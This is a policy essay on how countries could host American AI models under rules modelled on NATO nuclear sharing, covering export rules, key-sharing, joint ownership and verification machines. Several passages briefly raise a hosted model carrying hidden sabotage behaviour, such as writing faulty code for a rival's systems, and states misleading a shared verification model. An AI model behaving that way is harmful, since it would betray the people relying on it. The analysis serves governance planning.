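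To be independent, a host needs a supplier outside the United States, because American companies all answer to the same government. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, another American developer announced that it was releasing its newest models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. A host that wanted the best AI that week would have found two American suppliers restricted at once. Using a supplier from elsewhere at present means accepting a weaker European model or a Chinese one. Fortune (2026) noted after the shutdown that even France's Mistral lagged its American rivals.

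### Open-weight fallbacks

A host that has already downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it even after a complete and permanent cutoff. But open-weight models are less capable, especially in cybersecurity, where the June order hurt most. Woodward and Rogoyski cite British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. On 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the best closed models managed the most serious kind of attack on about 20, while Kimi K3 managed it on none.

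The gap was smaller in a simulated break-in to a company network. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. The testers had turned off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get all of that ability. The tests measured skill at attacking, but defenders need much the same skill to find flaws before attackers do.

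Running a large open model is also expensive. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights need about 2.8 terabytes of chip memory, so a host that owns no suitable chips gains little from downloading them.

The future supply of open models is also uncertain. Leicht warns that Chinese developers might stop publishing their weights once other countries depend on them, and the French council sees growing distrust of open models in Washington.

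The fallback is probably good enough today for translation, office work and most hospital paperwork. Cyber defenders have a harder problem, although Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most successful break-ins still exploit basic failings. Installing updates promptly and replacing default passwords will protect a host during a cutoff, whoever supplies its AI.

### AI latency

A month before the order, *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) proposed that Europe be able to build a good-enough model quickly without building one in advance. The paper calls this AI latency, after Japan's position of having no nuclear weapons but having the plutonium and industry to make them fairly quickly.

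Their plan starts with a coalition of willing countries, each with a laboratory or company that knows how to adapt open models. The members would run a joint programme to adapt such models repeatedly, share computing power and good data, and train people in every stage of building a model. Their governments would buy some open-source AI in peacetime and practise switching suppliers. They would also agree beforehand on what counts as a crisis.

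Ward-Jackson and McBride don't estimate the cost of latency. They compare it with building a fully independent European technology industry, which by one estimate would take $300 billion and ten years of investment. Latency should cost far less, and the engineers would do useful work in the meantime. It could still become expensive if governments started protecting their national laboratories from competition. Leicht warns that countries may then force their own businesses to use inferior AI and put off negotiating for better AI.

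The comparison with Japan is weaker in one respect, because a substitute model starts to become outdated as soon as its training ends, while a state can maintain a bomb for decades. If the cutoff lasted, Europe would have to keep building new models, which is the race that latency was supposed to avoid.

Latency is also too slow for a cutoff like June's, because Anthropic would have restored Fable before a European replacement was ready. On 12 June, however, nobody could know whether the order would last a day or several years. If sudden export restrictions had triggered the plan automatically, the coalition would have begun a costly training run and probably abandoned it 18 days later. If the coalition had waited a month to be sure, its hospitals and ministries would have relied during that month on whatever open-weight model they had already installed.

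## What rules and joint bodies hosted AI would need, and whether rivals could be included

After 1968 the United States had to argue that Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) allowed it to keep nuclear bombs in West Germany. An American company that runs a model in a foreign data centre does not have to make a similar argument, because no treaty defines the spread of AI from one state to another. The only American or international permission it needs is under American export law, which the United States can change without other countries' agreement.

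Woodward and Rogoyski write that two states' export offices, individual companies' terms of service and ad hoc bilateral deals now govern access to the best models. The host country therefore has no agreed text to cite if the terms of access change.

### How the Diffusion rule treated weights

The United States came closest to a general rule in January 2025. Days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually known as the AI Diffusion rule. It put the weights of advanced models under export control for the first time, in a new category, 4E091. The category covered closed models, meaning those with unpublished weights, if their training took more than 10^26 operations.

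The rule sorted countries into three groups. For model weights, the nationality of the company holding them mattered as much as the destination country.

| Where the weights would be | Held by a local company | Held by an American or allied company |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close partners, including Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands | Allowed at a secure site | Allowed at a secure site |
| Most other countries, including the UAE, Poland and Türkiye | Probably refused | Allowed at a secure site |
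| China and other states under an American arms embargo | Probably refused | Probably refused |

OpenAI could therefore have kept its most advanced weights in Abu Dhabi without a licence, but could hardly have given them to G42, its Emirati partner. This closely resembles the American view of custody in nuclear sharing, except that the custodians in Abu Dhabi would be a company's engineers instead of a military unit.

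The rule did not restrict API access. Officials reasoned that foreigners could benefit from a model without holding its weights, whereas a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently. The rule also exempted open-weight models, and closed models weaker than the best open one, since no one would have reason to steal a model when a better one was free to download.

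American control also extended to foreign models. If a French company trained a closed model above the threshold on chips subject to American export law, the rule applied to that model's weights. The nuclear arrangements gave the United States no such control over French warheads.

The threshold was easy to apply but would soon have become outdated. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a developer in December 2026 could match the performance of a January 2025 model trained with 10^26 operations using roughly a seventh of the computing, and the new model would fall outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged that better measures might emerge.

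The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected that the rule reduced dozens of countries to "second-tier status" and promised a replacement. But the exemption for allied companies was still in the federal code in August 2026, as eCFR's *§ 740.27 License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)* shows. BIS formally repealed the rule only that November, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026).

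Category 4E091 was therefore still formally in force when the Commerce Department cut off Fable and Mythos in June 2026, but officials had stopped enforcing it and used other powers. Those powers covered more than the category did, because the June order restricted the use of a running model, which the Diffusion rule had deliberately left unrestricted.

A new rule, mainly on chips and computing power, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying customers headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An American company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. Two administrations have treated American companies as trustworthy custodians abroad,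 although they disagreed about most of this policy.

### Where an "NPT for AI" would draw its line

Most proposals for an NPT for AI focus on stopping dangerous models from being built and barely cover sharing finished ones. The most detailed is a "Secure Chips Agreement", proposed by Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Its members would not export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state that failed to meet agreed safety and security standards. An international agency would help set the standards and check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material.

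Belfield thinks this could work because so few companies make advanced chips. Many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three firms, whereas each item on the main nuclear export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a state can't stockpile them and then ignore the rules. He would start with a registry of who owns which chips, and later add random audits and security features on the chips. Six large companies could supply most of the registry's data.

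AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as the plutonium or enriched uranium needed for a bomb. Smugglers have moved advanced chips to China despite export controls, and better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Even an old nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with its quality. The article recommends international standards bodies like the one for civil aviation instead.

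The objection about gradual value is the most serious for hosted AI. The NPT's drafters could ban the transfer of "nuclear weapons" without saying how good the weapons had to be, but a treaty on weights would need a capability threshold, and somebody would have to keep raising it as free models improved. The objection about chips is weaker against Belfield, who wants to slow access to new chips and doesn't need every old chip to stay where it is.

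But rules for host countries should not be based on access to chips. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than the enormous number needed to train a leading one. The Netherlands would presumably meet the standards in Belfield's agreement and get its chips, but the agreement would not settle whether an American company could place model weights there or what the Dutch government could do with them.

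| Rule | What a state may freely have | What the rule restricts |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, as the United States reads it | Nuclear-capable aircraft, training, joint planning | Warheads and control over them |
| AI Diffusion rule | Use of any model over a network | Weights of the most advanced closed models, and chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Advanced chips, if it meets the standards | Advanced chips, if it does not |
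| June 2026 order | Older models | Any foreign use of two models |

### A draft rule and three hosts

A rule closer to the NPT would ban the transfer of control over weights. The NPT does not define "control", but a new rule should. A workable definition is that a state controls a model if it can run the model, or a copy or altered version of it, after the leader has refused. This adapts the test Britain's delegate used in the NPT negotiations, which was whether a state could fire nuclear weapons without a nuclear power's agreement.

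Suppose the Dutch government hosts an American model and wants to fine-tune it by training it a little further on Dutch law and medical records. This changes the weights, but if it happens inside the protected hardware and the provider's key still locks the result, the Dutch cannot run the new version after a refusal, so they have gained no control under the definition.

But fine-tuning could still remove the model's safeguards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidelines for approved data centres, issued with the Diffusion rule, allowed fine-tuning that used up to 25 per cent of the computing in the original training. For a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, that limit is 10^26 operations, which equals the Diffusion rule's threshold for an advanced model. A limit on the amount of training therefore does little to protect the safeguards. The draft rule would need a second clause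 requiring the provider to test each altered version before releasing a key for it.

A host with a share of the key is an easier case, because it can stop the model from starting but can't start it alone. Some critics of NATO would call that veto a form of control. The definition rightly excludes the veto, because a host that can only block the model from starting has not acquired the capability.

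This answer, however, depends on the lock working. If Dutch engineers could extract the full key from a running machine, the Netherlands would have control regardless of the contract. Researchers might discover such a method at any time, so an arrangement that complied with the rule could later violate it without either government having done anything. The American claim to custody had a similar weakness in 1960, when it depended on one guard. The rule would therefore need regular tests of the locks and a duty to fix or withdraw any system that failed.

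The hardest case is a sealed copy for emergencies. The leader transfers no control if it alone can open the copy, but the copy is then useless in a cutoff like that of June 2026. Letting the host open the copy at will transfers control on delivery, even if the seal stays intact for years.

A compromise would be a seal that opens automatically after, say, 90 days without contact from the provider. But it would also open if Washington refused to renew access, because an automatic system cannot distinguish a refusal from a cut cable. Washington could then end the arrangement only by handing over the model. People would therefore have to judge whether an emergency was real. Unlocking the model could require three of five named allies to each release part of a key. They would do so after a natural disaster or an attack on the provider, but not if the United States had deliberately withdrawn the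 model.

That version resembles the American position of 1967 that the NPT would stop applying once a war began. A further problem is that the host could not prove afterwards that it had deleted every copy. A sensible emergency copy would therefore be an older model, no better than the best open-weight one. The Diffusion rule had already exempted such models. The host would get a model that its engineers knew and that worked with its software, and the leader would give away little that was not already public.

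| Host's position | Can it run the model after a refusal? | Does the draft rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes inside the locked system | No | Yes, if the provider tests each version |
| Holds a share of the key | No, while the lock holds | Yes, with regular tests of the lock |
| Can open a sealed copy itself | Yes | No, unless the model is no better than open ones |
| Needs several allies to open the copy | Only if they agree | Doubtful, since opening it is irreversible |

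The rule would also be politically difficult, because few governments would promise never to receive advanced weights unless they got dependable use of the models in return. The June order showed that they cannot rely on an informal expectation of access. States accepted the NPT's ban through a similar exchange, partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy.

### A planning group for hosted AI

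NATO's Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) is the obvious precedent for a body that gives host countries a say in hosted AI, though the new body would have more to do. NATO has never had to apply its guidelines on the first use of nuclear weapons to a real decision, but a rule on what a hosted model may do for the police would apply to thousands of requests on its first day.

Members of the joint body would need to know which model and version was running at each site, how it had performed in safety tests, and what an update would change. They would also need prompt reports of attempted break-ins and newly discovered weaknesses in the locks. Much of this information is commercially or militarily sensitive, so the body would probably have to be small.

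| Decision | What members would get first | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of use | A draft to discuss and amend | The leader sets a minimum, and each host may be stricter at home |
| Updates | Test results and time to run their own tests | The host may delay an update for a fixed period |
| Emergency suspension | Notice at the same moment as the provider | The leader alone, for up to 14 days |
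| Longer suspension | The evidence and a hearing | The leader, with vetted users exempt |
| Changes to the locks | A joint technical review | Leader and host together |

The 14-day limit would let Washington keep the power to act at once, which is the power it is least likely to give up. Under this rule, the order of 12 June would have lapsed on 26 June unless American officials had explained to the hosts why they needed longer. By then they might have learned that much weaker models could produce the same demonstration.

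Several researchers have recommended some of the rules hosted AI would need. Chatham House advises states that align themselves with a superpower to seek bilateral agreements that guarantee access and state the conditions for suspending it. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and some remedy when access fails. They cite satellite navigation as a warning. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe, despite decades of alliance, paid for its own system, Galileo.

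American officials resisted detailed rules on nuclear consultation because they feared an enemy would exploit them. Hostile users might likewise use a published threshold for suspension to work out how much misuse they can get away with. This risk is a fair reason to keep some technical details private, but it doesn't justify keeping the procedure secret, because a hacker gains nothing from knowing, for example, how many days the Dutch government has to appeal.

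With hosted AI, the company that provides the model can have a veto alongside the two governments. NATO never needed a bomb manufacturer's approval for a target, but an AI company can refuse a use that both governments want, as Anthropic did when it tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons. The company may also stop offering a model that loses money. A US promise not to forbid a service doesn't oblige anyone to provide it, so the host would also need a contract that guarantees a minimum period of supply.

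Providers should attend the meetings, because they know most about the models, but they should not vote on rules that affect their own sales. They would also have to attend separately, because OpenAI, for example, is unlikely to describe an unreleased model in front of Google. A host cannot treat a provider as an independent counterweight to the leader either. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that leading American developers have given the government the right to approve customers for their most advanced systems.

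A joint body for hosted AI might grow out of the working groups that the San Francisco Declaration's signatories agreed to set up in November 2026, or out of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain alliance. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) counts 24 signatories to Pax Silica, including the European Union, which joined in late June. It also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, that told governments they could not combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter. If it reflects the US government's view, hosts may find it easier to join an American forum than to create one whose agenda they help set.

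### Owning a model together

A consultative body leaves the model under American control. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, in *Access is Not Safety*, written for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, argue that middle-sized economies should instead build leading models together, because they now have to choose between depending on foreign AI and falling behind by avoiding it. Sweden might contribute low-carbon electricity and researchers, while others brought chips, data or industry. A few countries would start the partnership, and others would join as its institutions matured.

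The members would have guaranteed access to their own models and a say in how engineers trained them. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey consider the say in training as important as the access. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute found alarming behaviour in Mythos 5, the model Europe had just been trying to regain. A customer can test for such behaviour, but only the developer decides what the model learns during training. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that the partnership would not automatically be more careful, though its members could choose to be.

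Distributed training has made the idea more plausible than it was a few years ago. Developers used to need all their chips in one place, but data centres in different countries can now work on the same model, so Europe would not need a single site with an enormous power supply. However, the newest methods have not yet worked at the scale of the largest models. Even if Europe pooled all its chips, it would have only about a tenth of the operational AI computing of the United States.

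NATO governments never agreed on who could fire the missiles of the Multilateral Force (MLF), but a jointly owned AI model would be easier to share. Each member could hold a copy and use it in its own hospitals without asking the others. Members would still have to agree on what to train, which safeguards to include and when to publish the weights, but they could take months to decide.

Separate copies also create a problem that the MLF's mixed crews were meant to prevent. A member that left, or elected a government the others distrusted, would keep a working model. The partners could use the split keys and locked hardware described earlier, but each member would then need the consent of several foreign governments to use its copy, even though the partnership was founded to escape the veto of one.

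Belfield proposes a joint project that includes the United States. Washington, its allies and the companies would start with a pilot, expand it if it succeeded, and eventually merge the remaining leading projects into it. This would solve the shortage of chips and be closer to the Multilateral Force (MLF), since Washington would presumably want a veto. But American companies would have to give up the independent competition that makes them valuable, and they seem unlikely to do that while they are ahead.

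The United States would still have influence over a partnership that excluded it. Brookings notes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which are subject to American export controls. Brookings expects Washington to react to a serious joint effort, perhaps by attaching conditions to chip licences. The members would have some leverage, since American chip supplies depend on Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory. Brookings estimates that an effort centred on industrial AI would cost several hundred billion dollars.

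For most hosts, joint ownership looks like a long-term addition to hosting rather than a substitute. Even if the partners' model were a year or two behind the best, it would give them a fallback they controlled and a stronger position in negotiations with Washington.

### Hosting in a rival's country

NATO's hosts were treaty allies with American troops on their soil. Anyone who tried to seize a bomb at Kleine Brogel would have to fight American airmen, and if Belgium tried, it would be attacking the ally that protects it. Neither restraint would exist if an American company ran an advanced model in Shanghai.

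American policy is moving away from including China. A November 2026 rule requires a licence for chips in data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to stop these companies from getting around the chip controls through third countries. China launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July with 29 founding members.

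A rival country would have good reason to refuse to host an American AI system even if Washington offered one. The American provider could read the questions the rival's officials asked, and Washington could cut off the service when the rival most needed it. The model might also contain hidden behaviour, such as writing slightly faulty code when it recognised a Chinese power company's network. Nobody can yet inspect a model's weights well enough to rule this out.

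The leader would worry about losing the chips and the weights. American officials wanted safeguards against this even in friendlier countries. Under the Diffusion rule's guidelines for approved data centres, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, operators needed procedures against the seizure of chips, devices to detect tampering, vetted staff, and either roving guards or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Approved companies could put no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing in any one country outside the trusted group, which limited how much a single government could take.

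| Fear | Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of the host | No outside connection, local staff, encrypted data | The leader cannot see misuse or copying |
| Sabotage of the host | Long testing, a fixed version, checks by a second model | Behaviour that appears only in rare situations |
| Cutoff | Keys the leader cannot cancel early, an open-weight fallback | The leader cannot stop misuse quickly |
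| Seizure of the leader's chips | A small site, a cap per country, chips that need a licence | The host may resent the licence as another cutoff switch |
| Copying of the weights | Sealed hardware, limits on output, no leading models | A determined state that owns the building |

Several of these safeguards work against each other. Hiding the host's questions from the provider also hides any attempt at distillation, and if the leader cannot cancel a key, it cannot stop misuse. Allies can make up for such gaps with trust, lawsuits and their other shared interests, but rivals would have to rely on technology that is not yet good enough.

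The guidelines required extra protection for any connection fast enough to carry the weights out within six months. For a one-terabyte model, that speed is about 63,000 bytes a second. If each user receives 400 bytes of text a second, 160 simultaneous users would exceed it. A national service would have more users than that every day, so the operator could not detect theft from the volume of traffic alone.

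### A machine that both sides can stop

Rivals might accept hosting a system with strictly limited output. By the same arithmetic, a system that sent out only 100 bytes a second, enough for a short report, would take more than 300 years to leak a terabyte. It would be useless as a national assistant, but it could do a narrow job that both governments wanted done.

Suppose the United States and China had agreed to limit the size of new training runs and wanted to check each other's data centres without exposing commercial secrets. They could place a machine in a neutral country, guarded by both sides. Each government would feed it operating records from its own data centres, and the machine would report only whether the records were consistent with the agreement. Each government would hold a share of the key, so neither could run the machine alone.

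Every fear in the table is smaller in this case. Neither side could read the other's records, because only a brief verdict would leave the machine. To guard against sabotage, each government could supply its own model, and people would investigate whenever the two disagreed. If access were cut off, both sides would lose some information, but no hospital would have to close. The site would need few chips, so there would be little to gain by seizing it. An older or open-weight model might be good enough, which would leave nothing worth copying.

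The weakest point is the evidence given to the shared model. A state could falsify its records or practise on a similar model until it found a way to mislead the shared one. A clean verdict should therefore not count as proof, and a suspicious one should lead to an inspection. A simpler method might work better. Belfield describes a proposal to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, which can answer in time only if they are not busy with a large, undeclared job. This would not reveal what the chips were computing or require a shared model.

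Such a machine would be closer to the inspection equipment used in arms control. It would have little in common with nuclear sharing, since it would protect nobody and give neither side a capability it lacked. Rivals have accepted inspection equipment before, though slowly. Soviet objections to inspectors held up agreements for years, and the first agreements, in the early 1970s, relied on satellites and seismographs that each side operated itself. The IAEA adopted its model agreement on inspections about thirteen years after its founding.
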